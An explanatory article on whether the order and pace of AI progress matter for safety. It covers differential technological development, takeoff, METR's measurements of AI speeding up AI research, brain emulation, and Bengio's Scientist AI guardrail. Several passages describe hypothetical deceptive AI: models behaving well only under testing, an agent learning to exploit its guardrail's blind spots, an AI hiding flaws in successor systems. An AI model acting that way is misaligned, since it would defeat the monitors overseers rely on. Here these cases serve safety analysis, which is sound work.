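# Whether the Order and Pace of AI Capability Gains Matter for Safety

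## What order and pace mean, and why they could affect safety

The development path of artificial intelligence (AI) is the order and speed with which AI capabilities, knowledge about safety, and coordination between AI developers arrive. Two paths can lead to equally capable AI and still differ in how much goes wrong along the way. For example, software makers might repair the flaws in their programs before cheap AI tools for finding such flaws spread, or the tools might spread first and let attackers exploit the flaws before they are repaired. Researchers who study development paths ask whether some are safer than others, and whether anyone can choose which one to take.

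Whether order and pace matter is a separate question from whether advanced AI is a good idea. Someone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, is inevitable may still care a good deal about what gets finished before it. Someone who would prefer that AGI never arrived also has reason to ask which delays help, because some may not.

### Order, gradualness and date

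People who want a technology to slow down may want its advances to come in a different order, in smaller steps, or later. A policy that achieves one of these goals can be useless for another. Biotechnology has some clear examples.

Order is about which developments come first. Cheap benchtop DNA printers would let a small laboratory make its own genetic sequences. Ideally, software that screens requests against the sequences of dangerous pathogens should be in place before the printers go on sale. Delaying the printers, even by fifty years, would achieve little unless someone built the screening in that time, and if the screening worked by next year, the printers could go on sale then. Delay is therefore only an indirect way to get the order right. The direct way is to work harder on screening, or to slow the printers' development whenever screening falls behind.

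Gradualness is about how large the steps in capability are, regardless of when they happen. For example, biologists have good reason to observe a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, in a limited setting before anyone tries it across a continent. When steps are small, people can learn of dangers from early mishaps while the stakes are low. They can also do safety work with a fair idea of what the finished technology will look like, which is hard if it appears all at once. The useful policies for gradualness are forecasting jumps, making them visible to outsiders, and slowing down after a breakthrough.

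Delaying a technology gives people time for work that nobody has yet thought to put first, such as writing laws, developing professional norms and debating in public. Scientists such as Jennifer Doudna have asked for a society-wide conversation before anyone edits genes that children would inherit, and no single invention would complete that conversation. Delay is less targeted than a planned order, but it also depends less on foresight, since a planned order only works if the planners guessed correctly what had to come first.

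The aims of taking smaller steps and delaying the dangerous stage can conflict. Smaller steps usually delay that stage, but delaying a technology can make the eventual step larger if its ingredients accumulate in the meantime.

### State risk and transition risk

Whether it helps for an AI capability to arrive later depends on the risks people face while they wait. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", arises once, when the world passes from one condition to another. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly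 all cognitive work. That risk depends on how well prepared the builders are when it happens.

State risk is a reason to build superintelligence sooner, while transition risk is a reason to wait. To take invented numbers, suppose that building it today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that each year of preparation cuts the remaining transition risk by a tenth. Suppose too that without superintelligence the world faces a yearly risk *s* of catastrophe from pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats, and that superintelligence would end that risk. After waiting *t* years, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*t* × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9^*t*).

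| Years of waiting | Total risk if *s* is 0.2% a year | Total risk if *s* is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 21.1% |
| 30 | 6.2% | 45.7% |

With the low state risk, waiting ten years nearly halves the danger, but waiting thirty is slightly worse than waiting ten because further preparation brings diminishing returns. With the high state risk, every year of waiting increases the danger. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about speed if they have different estimates of the other risks.

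Bostrom thinks the state risk of the world before advanced AI is low relative to the step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the relevant part of his book, gives this as a big reason why he considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. The same discussion raises the "Great Filter" as an objection. We see no sign of other civilisations, so perhaps something commonly stops them, and if it still lies ahead of humanity and is not AI, the state risk is larger than it looks. Anyone who gives most weight to people now alive has a further reason to hurry, since advanced technology might save some who would otherwise die before it arrives.

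The table leaves out dangerous states that can arise on the way to advanced technology, which matter a great deal for AI. If many groups have a weapon and nobody has a defence against it, risk accumulates every month until the defence arrives. It is wise to get through such a state quickly, but not to hurry into it.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom drew a policy from this idea years before *Superintelligence*, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, because there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. He later generalised this point as the technology completion conjecture. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that can copy themselves in the wild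 could cause an existential catastrophe. He argued that we can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed using this influence to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this policy differential technological development.

Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. If the offensive version comes first and knowledge of how to make it spreads, nobody can undo that spread, and everyone depends on the restraint of every holder until somebody develops a defence. Bostrom wanted working defences in place before offensive capabilities became available to "many independent powers". That phrase leaves room for a period in which one or two powers could attack. He wanted a similar order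 for biotechnology, with vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors first and biological weapons as late as possible.

The policy has to be differential because slowing all research equally lengthens the period when an offensive capability has spread but the defence isn't ready. If the capability would spread in year 10 and the defence would be ready in year 14, the gap is four years. Halving the speed of all research moves those dates to years 20 and 28, which doubles the gap, though it also delays the start of the risk and gives people ten more years to notice it. Getting the defence alone ready four years sooner closes the gap completely.

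The scheme needs someone to carry it out and someone to identify which technologies are protective. Meeting both needs is harder than it looks. To find out why, the physicist Michael Nielsen went through Bostrom's passage almost line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024).

Bostrom had conceded that how much "we" can affect depends on how we define "we". Nielsen's cases give some idea of who that might be. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, to restrict sales to China. This delayed the technology's spread, but it is not obvious how to create another such monopoly, because people in the semiconductor industry gave Nielsen different explanations of how ASML's came about. Nielsen also thinks it plausible that public opposition held back some kinds of nuclear technology by making them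 expensive, and regards Bostrom as too dismissive of imperfect bans, since people still fit locks even though they do not stop a determined burglar.

Markets sometimes make technology safer. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because customers could see that they were in danger. Nielsen calls this the safety loop. It works badly when the harm falls on third parties, comes late, or is hard to measure, and many of the harms people fear from advanced AI are like this.

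It is hard to tell protective technology from dangerous technology. Many analysts argued that even a shield against long-range missiles, such as Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, could be dangerous. They argued that a country behind a shield has less to fear from retaliation and so is more likely to strike first, and that its rival, seeing this, might do something rash before the shield is finished. Vaccines protect people, but a government could withhold them from an enemy or develop them to cover its own biological attack. Some well-informed people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, since they might help humans keep up with AI. Others find them obviously offensive, since they would give companies and governments access to people's minds. Bostrom has classed as dangerous any geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate alone, which would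 surprise many who see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change.

Superintelligence is the hardest technology to classify as protective or dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth speeding up, partly because he thought it would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the development of defences against them. Nielsen replies that this holds only if superintelligence helps defence more than offence, and that few people today would call it protective. He suspects that this change in opinion is partly a matter of fashion, since public worry has shifted from nanotechnology to AI.

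Nielsen grants that existing technologies are often easy to sort into good and bad, as with flame-retardant building materials, and doubts only that anyone can do this for the long-run effects of something new. Nielsen's practical advice is modest, which is to keep re-examining the label and to get independent judgements from people with different views. The examples seem to rule out any fixed list of good and bad technologies. They are a weaker objection to a claim about a particular sequence, such as "repair this class of software flaw before releasing a tool that finds it", where one can say who would attack, with what, and what the repair would stop. The missile shield, though, is a problem even for specific claims. The analysts feared how a rival would behave in the months before the defence was ready, and an argument that compares only the finished technologies will miss that danger.

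### Takeoff, overhang and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes two versions common in the literature. A hard takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is swift and breaks sharply with history. A soft takeoff is slow and incremental, and produces fairly stable machines that do not improve themselves in exponential cycles. This contrast combines speed, smoothness and self-improvement, which can vary separately. For example, progress that doubles every few months with no jumps is smooth, but may still be too fast for a legislature or a safety team to follow.

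An overhang is a stock of unused chips or algorithms that permits a sudden jump in capability once someone applies it. If a capability is missing only an idea, and companies keep installing chims in the meantime, whoever has the idea can use all those chips at once. The stock can build quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, if the idea comes three years late, quarterly additions will be about fifteen times as large by then.

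In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Part of this loop is already running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent months examining it from inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times) and judged that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this explanation for the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain how to interpret it.

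If overall AI progress doubles while computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress must more than double. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, explains why in the post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their earlier rate. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

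Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function of economics, so that the rate of discovery varies with the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about twelve.

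The figure of ten is uncertain because the square root is an assumption and squaring magnifies any error in the inputs. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally at the start, the same reasoning converts METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 into about 2.6 to 25 times the labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Each better model speeds up research, but each discovery leaves a harder one to make. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. Otherwise, the speed-up fades. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is some evidence that the first effect is stronger, but it covers only one company and a short period.

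### How fast AI is moving in late 2026

The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, defined it as how long humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. The leading models of early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time in January, after revising the set of tasks.

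The recent rate is faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot. It also reports that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks in November that would take people far longer, and still found some capabilities growing exponentially. In a year, the horizon grows a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. The difference matters for anything that takes a fixed amount of time. If a repair takes six months to reach every computer, the horizon grows by about 80% in that time at the older rate and nearly triples at the recent one.

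ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis, treating human completion times as uncertain, whereas METR had treated them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not account for the possibility that METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

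The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by merging many benchmarks into one scale, also shows a speed-up. The best score grew almost twice as fast over the two years to the end of 2025 as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024. To test whether the speed-up was general, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to each of four measures. It then compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit, chiefly six months ahead. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one, two to three times steeper, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several curves that keep bending upwards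 did nearly as well, so it remained unclear whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

Newer scores fit the second somewhat better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues say is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The highest score a year before was 154. If the scale has held steady, that is a gain of 20 points in twelve months, compared with about 28 points in the thirty-two months after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

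Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Progress there followed a single straight line, but the test had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to spot. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answer and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement, rewarding what works. METR's latest tests included some work that a computer cannot easily mark, according to Newsroom America. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

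AI capabilities are already arriving in a particular order, though nobody chose it for safety reasons. AI systems are further ahead on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement. This may help more with defending software, where a computer can test a repair, than with research into whether an AI system is trustworthy, where much of the difficulty is knowing what a good answer would look like.

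Anyone who proposes a different path has to say what should come first, what that would gain over AI's current path, who could bring it about when the time horizon nearly triples during half a year of negotiation, and how the attempt could go wrong. Bostrom's nanotechnology example is clear about what should come first and why, but it leaves the work to an undefined "we". The missile shield example shows how an attempt could go wrong, because the danger came from what a rival might do before the defence was finished.

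## Which kind of advanced mind should be built first

Bostrom's nanotechnology example was about getting a defence ready before a weapon. Some researchers have applied similar reasoning to minds. If superintelligence is dangerous because nobody knows how to control it, it might be better to create a safer kind of advanced mind first and use its help. The main candidates are copies of human brains running on computers, people with genetically enhanced intelligence, and AI that makes predictions but pursues no goals.

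Companies already sell general-purpose AI agents, which plan and act on their users' behalf, and use these agents to help build better ones. Anyone who wants another kind of advanced mind to come first has to develop it very quickly or hold back the development of agents.

### Brain emulation before AI

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into software. Technicians would scan a preserved brain finely enough to record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. They would then simulate the brain on a computer, using a model of how neurons respond to signals and change over time. If it worked, the simulation would think and behave as that person would. Its makers would have to understand neurons very well but would not need a theory of intelligence.

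In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether it would be good for whole brain emulation to arrive before AI. *Superintelligence 27* lists three hoped-for benefits, with his doubts about each. The first is that we know more about how humans behave than about how a new AI would. Bostrom's doubts are that this advantage shrinks once somebody starts modifying the emulation, and that an AI, unlike the brain, can be designed to be understood.

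The second argument for building emulations first is that they would inherit human values. However, a copy might need to be more exact to keep a person's values than to do useful work, so a company could sell emulations that are good at accounting but less kind than the people they were copied from. Even a perfect copy could behave badly, as many humans do.

The third is a slower takeoff, which might happen because emulations use computers inefficiently, leaving less of a hardware overhang, or because they differ from people only in speed and number. This would make control easier but would also give several groups time to catch up with the leader. Bostrom thinks a world of many competing powers would be worse.

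It is unclear whether brain emulation would lead to a slower takeoff. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* includes Bostrom's point that the order in which scanning, hardware and neuron models mature affects how much warning people would get. If hardware came last, researchers would probably run slow and partial emulations for years beforehand. If only a good neuron model was missing, the first working model could lead to a large population of emulations almost at once.

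Brain research may also lead developers to build "neuromorphic" AI long before anyone can copy a whole brain. This kind of AI is partly modelled on the brain but is not a copy of any person. It would have no particular reason to share human values, and it would be harder to understand than a system designed to be understood. Bostrom considers it less safe than other forms of AI.

One way to reduce this risk is to work on scanning first and neuron models last, since a better microscope would probably help AI developers less than a better account of how neurons compute. But that order would also make emulations arrive most abruptly.

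Bostrom's other worry is that emulations might not end the danger from AI. *Whole brain emulation*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that creating emulations is dangerous in itself, because they could outperform people by running faster and being copied. It adds that emulations might still be less intelligent than other forms of AI, in which case somebody would probably build those too, and the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

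Emulations might make the second transition safer. They would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them, which should make it easier to control. The group leading in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rivals rushing it. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both transitions is unclear.

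Suppose, for illustration, that building AI directly carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and creating emulations carries 5%. Building emulations first is then safer only if the later step to AI carries a risk below about 5.3%, so emulations would have to cut the danger of AI nearly in half. Now suppose there is also an even chance that emulation research produces neuromorphic AI first, with a risk of 15%. That possibility adds 7.5 percentage points of risk, and creating emulations adds another 2.5. The total is 10%, the same as building AI directly, even if emulations then make AI perfectly safe.

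According to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humans can solve the control problem, who worry little about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or competing powers, and who want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. It also makes more sense if they expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. That last condition now looks decisive, because promoting emulation can change which technology arrives first only if the two would otherwise arrive close together.

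Brain emulation is far behind AI. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since the 1980s, and they still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If it has 170 trillion connections and each takes 100 bits to describe, storing the wiring alone would take more than 25,000 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Early emulations would therefore be very expensive to run, and people would still want to build cheaper AI. Unless AI development halts for a long time, advanced AI will almost certainly arrive before emulation.

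### Enhanced people before AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that genetically enhanced people should guide the transition to superintelligence. They think the first serious attempt to control a superintelligence has to succeed, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again. They believe today's researchers aren't capable of this, but people considerably more intelligent than anyone now alive might be. Bostrom has also described improving human cognition first as perhaps the most attractive route to machine superintelligence.

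Human enhancement has a much safer first step than emulation. Enhanced people would grow up among other people, think at roughly human speed, and be impossible to copy. If creating them adds almost no risk of catastrophe, even a modest improvement in how the world handles AI would be a net gain. But some of them might work on making AI more capable, and since they would be good at it, AI might arrive sooner. Enhancement helps safety only if it improves people's ability to control AI more than it speeds up AI development, or if something else is holding AI back.

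The main drawback of enhancing human intelligence is the time it would take. Parents could in principle select or edit embryos for genes associated with intelligence, but a child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but no existing gene therapy makes an adult more intelligent. Intelligence depends on a very large number of genes with tiny effects, many of which act while the brain is developing.

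Somebody would have to hold AI back for those 25 years. If governments agreed to a worldwide halt with a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year, it would have about a 47% chance of lasting that long, or 78% if the yearly chance of collapse were 1%. If the halt failed after fifteen years, the very bright people it was meant to wait for would still be teenagers, and if chip production had continued, there would also be a large hardware overhang. State risk would also add up over the 25 years, to about 5% or 40% at the two yearly rates used earlier, 0.2% and 2% respectively.

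Yudkowsky and Soares do not think enhancement can win a race against AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for an international halt, which they would want even if nobody were working on enhancement. Enhancement is best understood as a way to use a long halt. Other programmes can produce something useful during a halt of two or three years, so they are a better choice for anyone who doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades.

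### AI that predicts but does not act

The third candidate is a kind of AI, and work on building it has begun. Its leading advocate is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and leads the nonprofit LawZero as its scientific director. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it.

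"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" breaks agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a weather model has no preference about the weather. The paper argues that an AI needs all three properties to pose most of the risks of humans losing control, so removing any one would prevent those risks. For extra safety, it proposes restricting both goal-directedness and affordances. Its Scientist AI is meant to have no preferences about outcomes and to do nothing but answer questions with probabilities.

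The 2025 design has two parts. The world model proposes causal theories to explain the data and gives each a weight. The weight depends on how well the theory predicts the data and on how short it is, since the initial probability of a theory falls exponentially with its length. If each extra bit halves that probability, a theory ten bits longer than a rival has to predict the data about a thousand times better to draw level. The inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

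P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.6 and gives a drug a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while another has a weight of 0.4 and gives a 50% chance. Scientist AI should answer 20.6%, the weighted average. A system that used only the theory with more weight would answer 1%, which could be a fatal mistake. Nobody can list every theory, so in practice a neural network has to approximate the average. As of 2025, researchers had used such methods only for short theories in narrow fields.

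Scientist AI could aid research by proposing hypotheses and estimating which experiment would best distinguish between them. It could act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that the agent's proposed action would cause various harms. Software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold that people set. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use the system for research on building superintelligence more safely.

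### The safety argument for Scientist AI

A model trained on human writing can easily learn to imitate people, including their wish to stay alive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) details the newer version of the design, which is meant to prevent this by labelling the training data. Most text is labelled as a record that somebody said something, while mathematical proofs, program outputs and direct measurements are labelled as facts. When the system reads that someone called the Earth flat, it has to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat as part of explaining why the person said so. Users can then ask what is true rather than what a person would say.

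The other main requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training never depends on what happens when people use the system's answers. Earlier researchers worried that an AI rewarded for making good predictions might lie to get more computers, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Scientist AI learns only to explain a fixed set of past data, so its training gives it no reward for changing the future. Under this requirement, developers also cannot choose between two versions of it by seeing which did better after release.

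A prediction can still influence events. If many people trusted the system's election forecasts, a forecast for either candidate might make that candidate win, so either forecast would be correct. To deal with this, the system is designed to predict what would happen if it gave a particular answer. Separate software, with rules that people can inspect, then selects which answer to release.

The main mathematical result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

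chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Among all possible randomly initialised predictors, *R* is the largest share that is dangerous at any one level of training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share at that level. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

*R* is probably small. The guardrail uses the same predictor, so to carry out an elaborate harmful plan, the predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many different questions, and few random predictors would do that. The argument about *C* is weaker, because training does not choose evenly among predictors with the same error, and some are easier to reach than others. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should not favour the dangerous ones, since it never rewards consequences,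 but they assume a limit on *C* rather than prove one. They also accept that beliefs the network cannot put into words might stay hidden.

Even if *C* is small, the result has a narrow scope. It covers hidden goals in a single predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor. It also measures danger by what can be inferred from the training data, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

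The work has nevertheless made Bengio more optimistic about the prospects for safety "by a big margin", according to Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*.

### What has been built so far

Most of the published progress is theoretical. The 2026 paper lists what data labelling must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two planned tests. One is to train models with fewer than about ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other is to retrain a larger existing model partly with the new method. That would give a more capable system at much lower cost, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to training from scratch.

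Bengio wants to show that the new training makes models more honest without making them less capable, but in early experiments LawZero found that most freely downloadable models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little retraining on any data. He suspects that their developers had tuned them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after retraining may not mean that a model has lost any real ability.

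LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview and was negotiating with governments for much more. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero's research page lists papers but no trained Scientist AI. In one of the papers, existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect whether and where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so models might be able to detect when they are being trained. That is a reason to worry about ordinary models that behave well only during training or testing, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

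### Turning a predictor into an agent

The obvious objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent. A user could ask which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A simple program could do this thousands of times a day. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025 and proposed having a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers. They also proposed security measures and laws, because they did not think technical measures alone would be enough.

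By 2026 Bengio went further and proposed building the agent on purpose. In the interview he said the predictor could estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and actions could be chosen accordingly. The risk is that the part choosing actions learns to find cases the guardrail misjudges. He would train both parts as a single network so that the part choosing actions never learns to exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent, but the published result covers only the predictor, and LawZero describes agents as current research.

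This answer also helps with the objection that customers want agents. Companies would have little reason to sell a system that only answers questions if their rivals sold one that did the work. Bengio thinks an agent based on Scientist AI would cost about as much to train as existing ones, because it can use the same raw data, network designs and training techniques. Only the training objective and the way the data is presented would change. He also expects it to reason better. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it made AI more capable. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics, and that competition left them little attention for anything except small improvements to what they already do.

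That reply explains why companies have not tried the method, but it is not evidence that the method is more capable. Companies train agents by reinforcement learning, which has been very successful commercially. Bengio once showed reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". Scientist AI would instead have to learn to act from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Experiments are needed to find out whether it could match agents that learn from their own attempts, and the small models that LawZero plans to train may not settle the question.

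Wiblin also described why many safety researchers prefer to work on existing systems. If the present course has a 50% chance of ending in disaster and fixing the worst problems would cut this to 10%, those fixes would reduce the risk four times as much as a better method that took it from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that the world can afford to do both. That seems right for money, but researchers' time is scarcer. The comparison also depends on whether the fixes keep working as AI becomes more capable, which Bengio doubts.

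### Which orders are still possible

General agents already exist, so a predictor cannot be built before them. It could still be built before superintelligent agents, or before AI does most of the work of designing its successors. Bengio cares especially about building it before AI takes over that design work, because a deceptive AI could hide flaws in later systems whose code people can no longer read in full.

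The guardrail is the version most likely to arrive in time, since companies could add it to the agents they already have. At first it might roughly double the computing needed, if developers have to train a second model of equal ability. Bengio thinks a guardrail would need less because it specialises in predicting harm. But the 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so how much less it needs depends on how far the ability to predict harm can be separated from general ability. A weaker guardrail could still be useful as an independent check. As an example of monitoring that isn't independent, Wiblin cited Anthropic using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which is a problem if one doesn't already trust Mythos.

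Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and think it may come too late to matter. The rate of progress supports the second concern. In April, Bengio said the engineering needed to speed up over the coming year or two. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years, and a guardrail designed to match today's agents would have to work on very different ones by the time it was finished.

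Speeding up an application of AI, such as a fact-checking tool, would be easier than promoting a different kind of AI. The application's makers can use whichever model is best and replace it when a better one appears, so they benefit from everyone else's spending. People who promote a different kind of AI have to compete with that spending. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, calls this second strategy "differential paradigm development". Forethought thinks it may have a large and lasting effect, because later developers build on whatever foundations exist. But it also warns that some kinds of AI may become dominant whatever anyone does, that the dominant kinds tend to have rich backers, and that a successful new kind could speed up AI as a whole.

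Forethought suggests the realistic aim is to fund promising early-stage approaches well enough for a serious trial. Scientist AI is a good example of such an approach, and a trial would cost far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars the leading companies are spending. Governments could also subsidise safer kinds of AI or tax the others, and researchers could publish honesty tests that show buyers a safer system's advantages.

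Among smaller choices, Forethought prefers agents assembled from language models and ordinary software to agents trained as a single unit, because people can see more of what the assembled ones are doing. *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI*, an older essay in which FAI means superintelligence that does a good job of helping humans, similarly recommends advancing kinds of AI that are easier to interpret. It also cautions that guesses about which kinds will be easy to secure may be unreliable. People develop reliable intuitions by practising in a regular environment and finding out when they are wrong, and nobody has had such practice with AGI.

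## Defences before attacks: software security and cryptography in 2026

Computer security is the clearest test so far of whether protective uses of AI can arrive before harmful ones. Defenders and attackers want the same models, and many already have some of them. Within months, each side can see who got ahead.

Defenders looking for software flaws to repair need the same skill as attackers looking for flaws to exploit. Developers can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but they can't make it good at finding flaws only for honest people. Whether flaws are repaired before attackers exploit them therefore depends on who gets a capable model first and how quickly everyone installs the repairs.

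Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is optimistic about the contest between attack and defence. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, deliberately speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. Bostrom would also hold back dangerous technologies, but Buterin puts more weight on building defences, partly because he distrusts any authority powerful enough to decide what everyone else may build. The defences he lists include protection against disease, sturdier infrastructure, secure software, and tools that help people judge claims and reach agreement.

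The proposal assumes that some technologies favour defence, as encryption does. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, but adds almost no work for the defender. Ordinary software may also favour defence in the long run, because repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker, and a company can use the best available model to find and repair the flaws in its own code that the model can detect. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw on one computer, so attacks could do a lot of damage before defenders gain that advantage.

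### What defenders gained

The simplest way to favour defenders is to give them a new model before its general release. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and at first gave only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The week before, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, and referred to "a limited window" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

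Software makers have made some use of that window. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports figures from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Many such flaws are minor, so the counts exaggerate how much safer the software became.

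A more lasting defence is to prove that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw. Testing can't do this. Even a ten-byte input has about 10^24 possible values, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 38 million years to test them all. A formal proof covers every value at once. Someone states precisely what the program must never do, then writes a proof in a language that lets a computer check each step.

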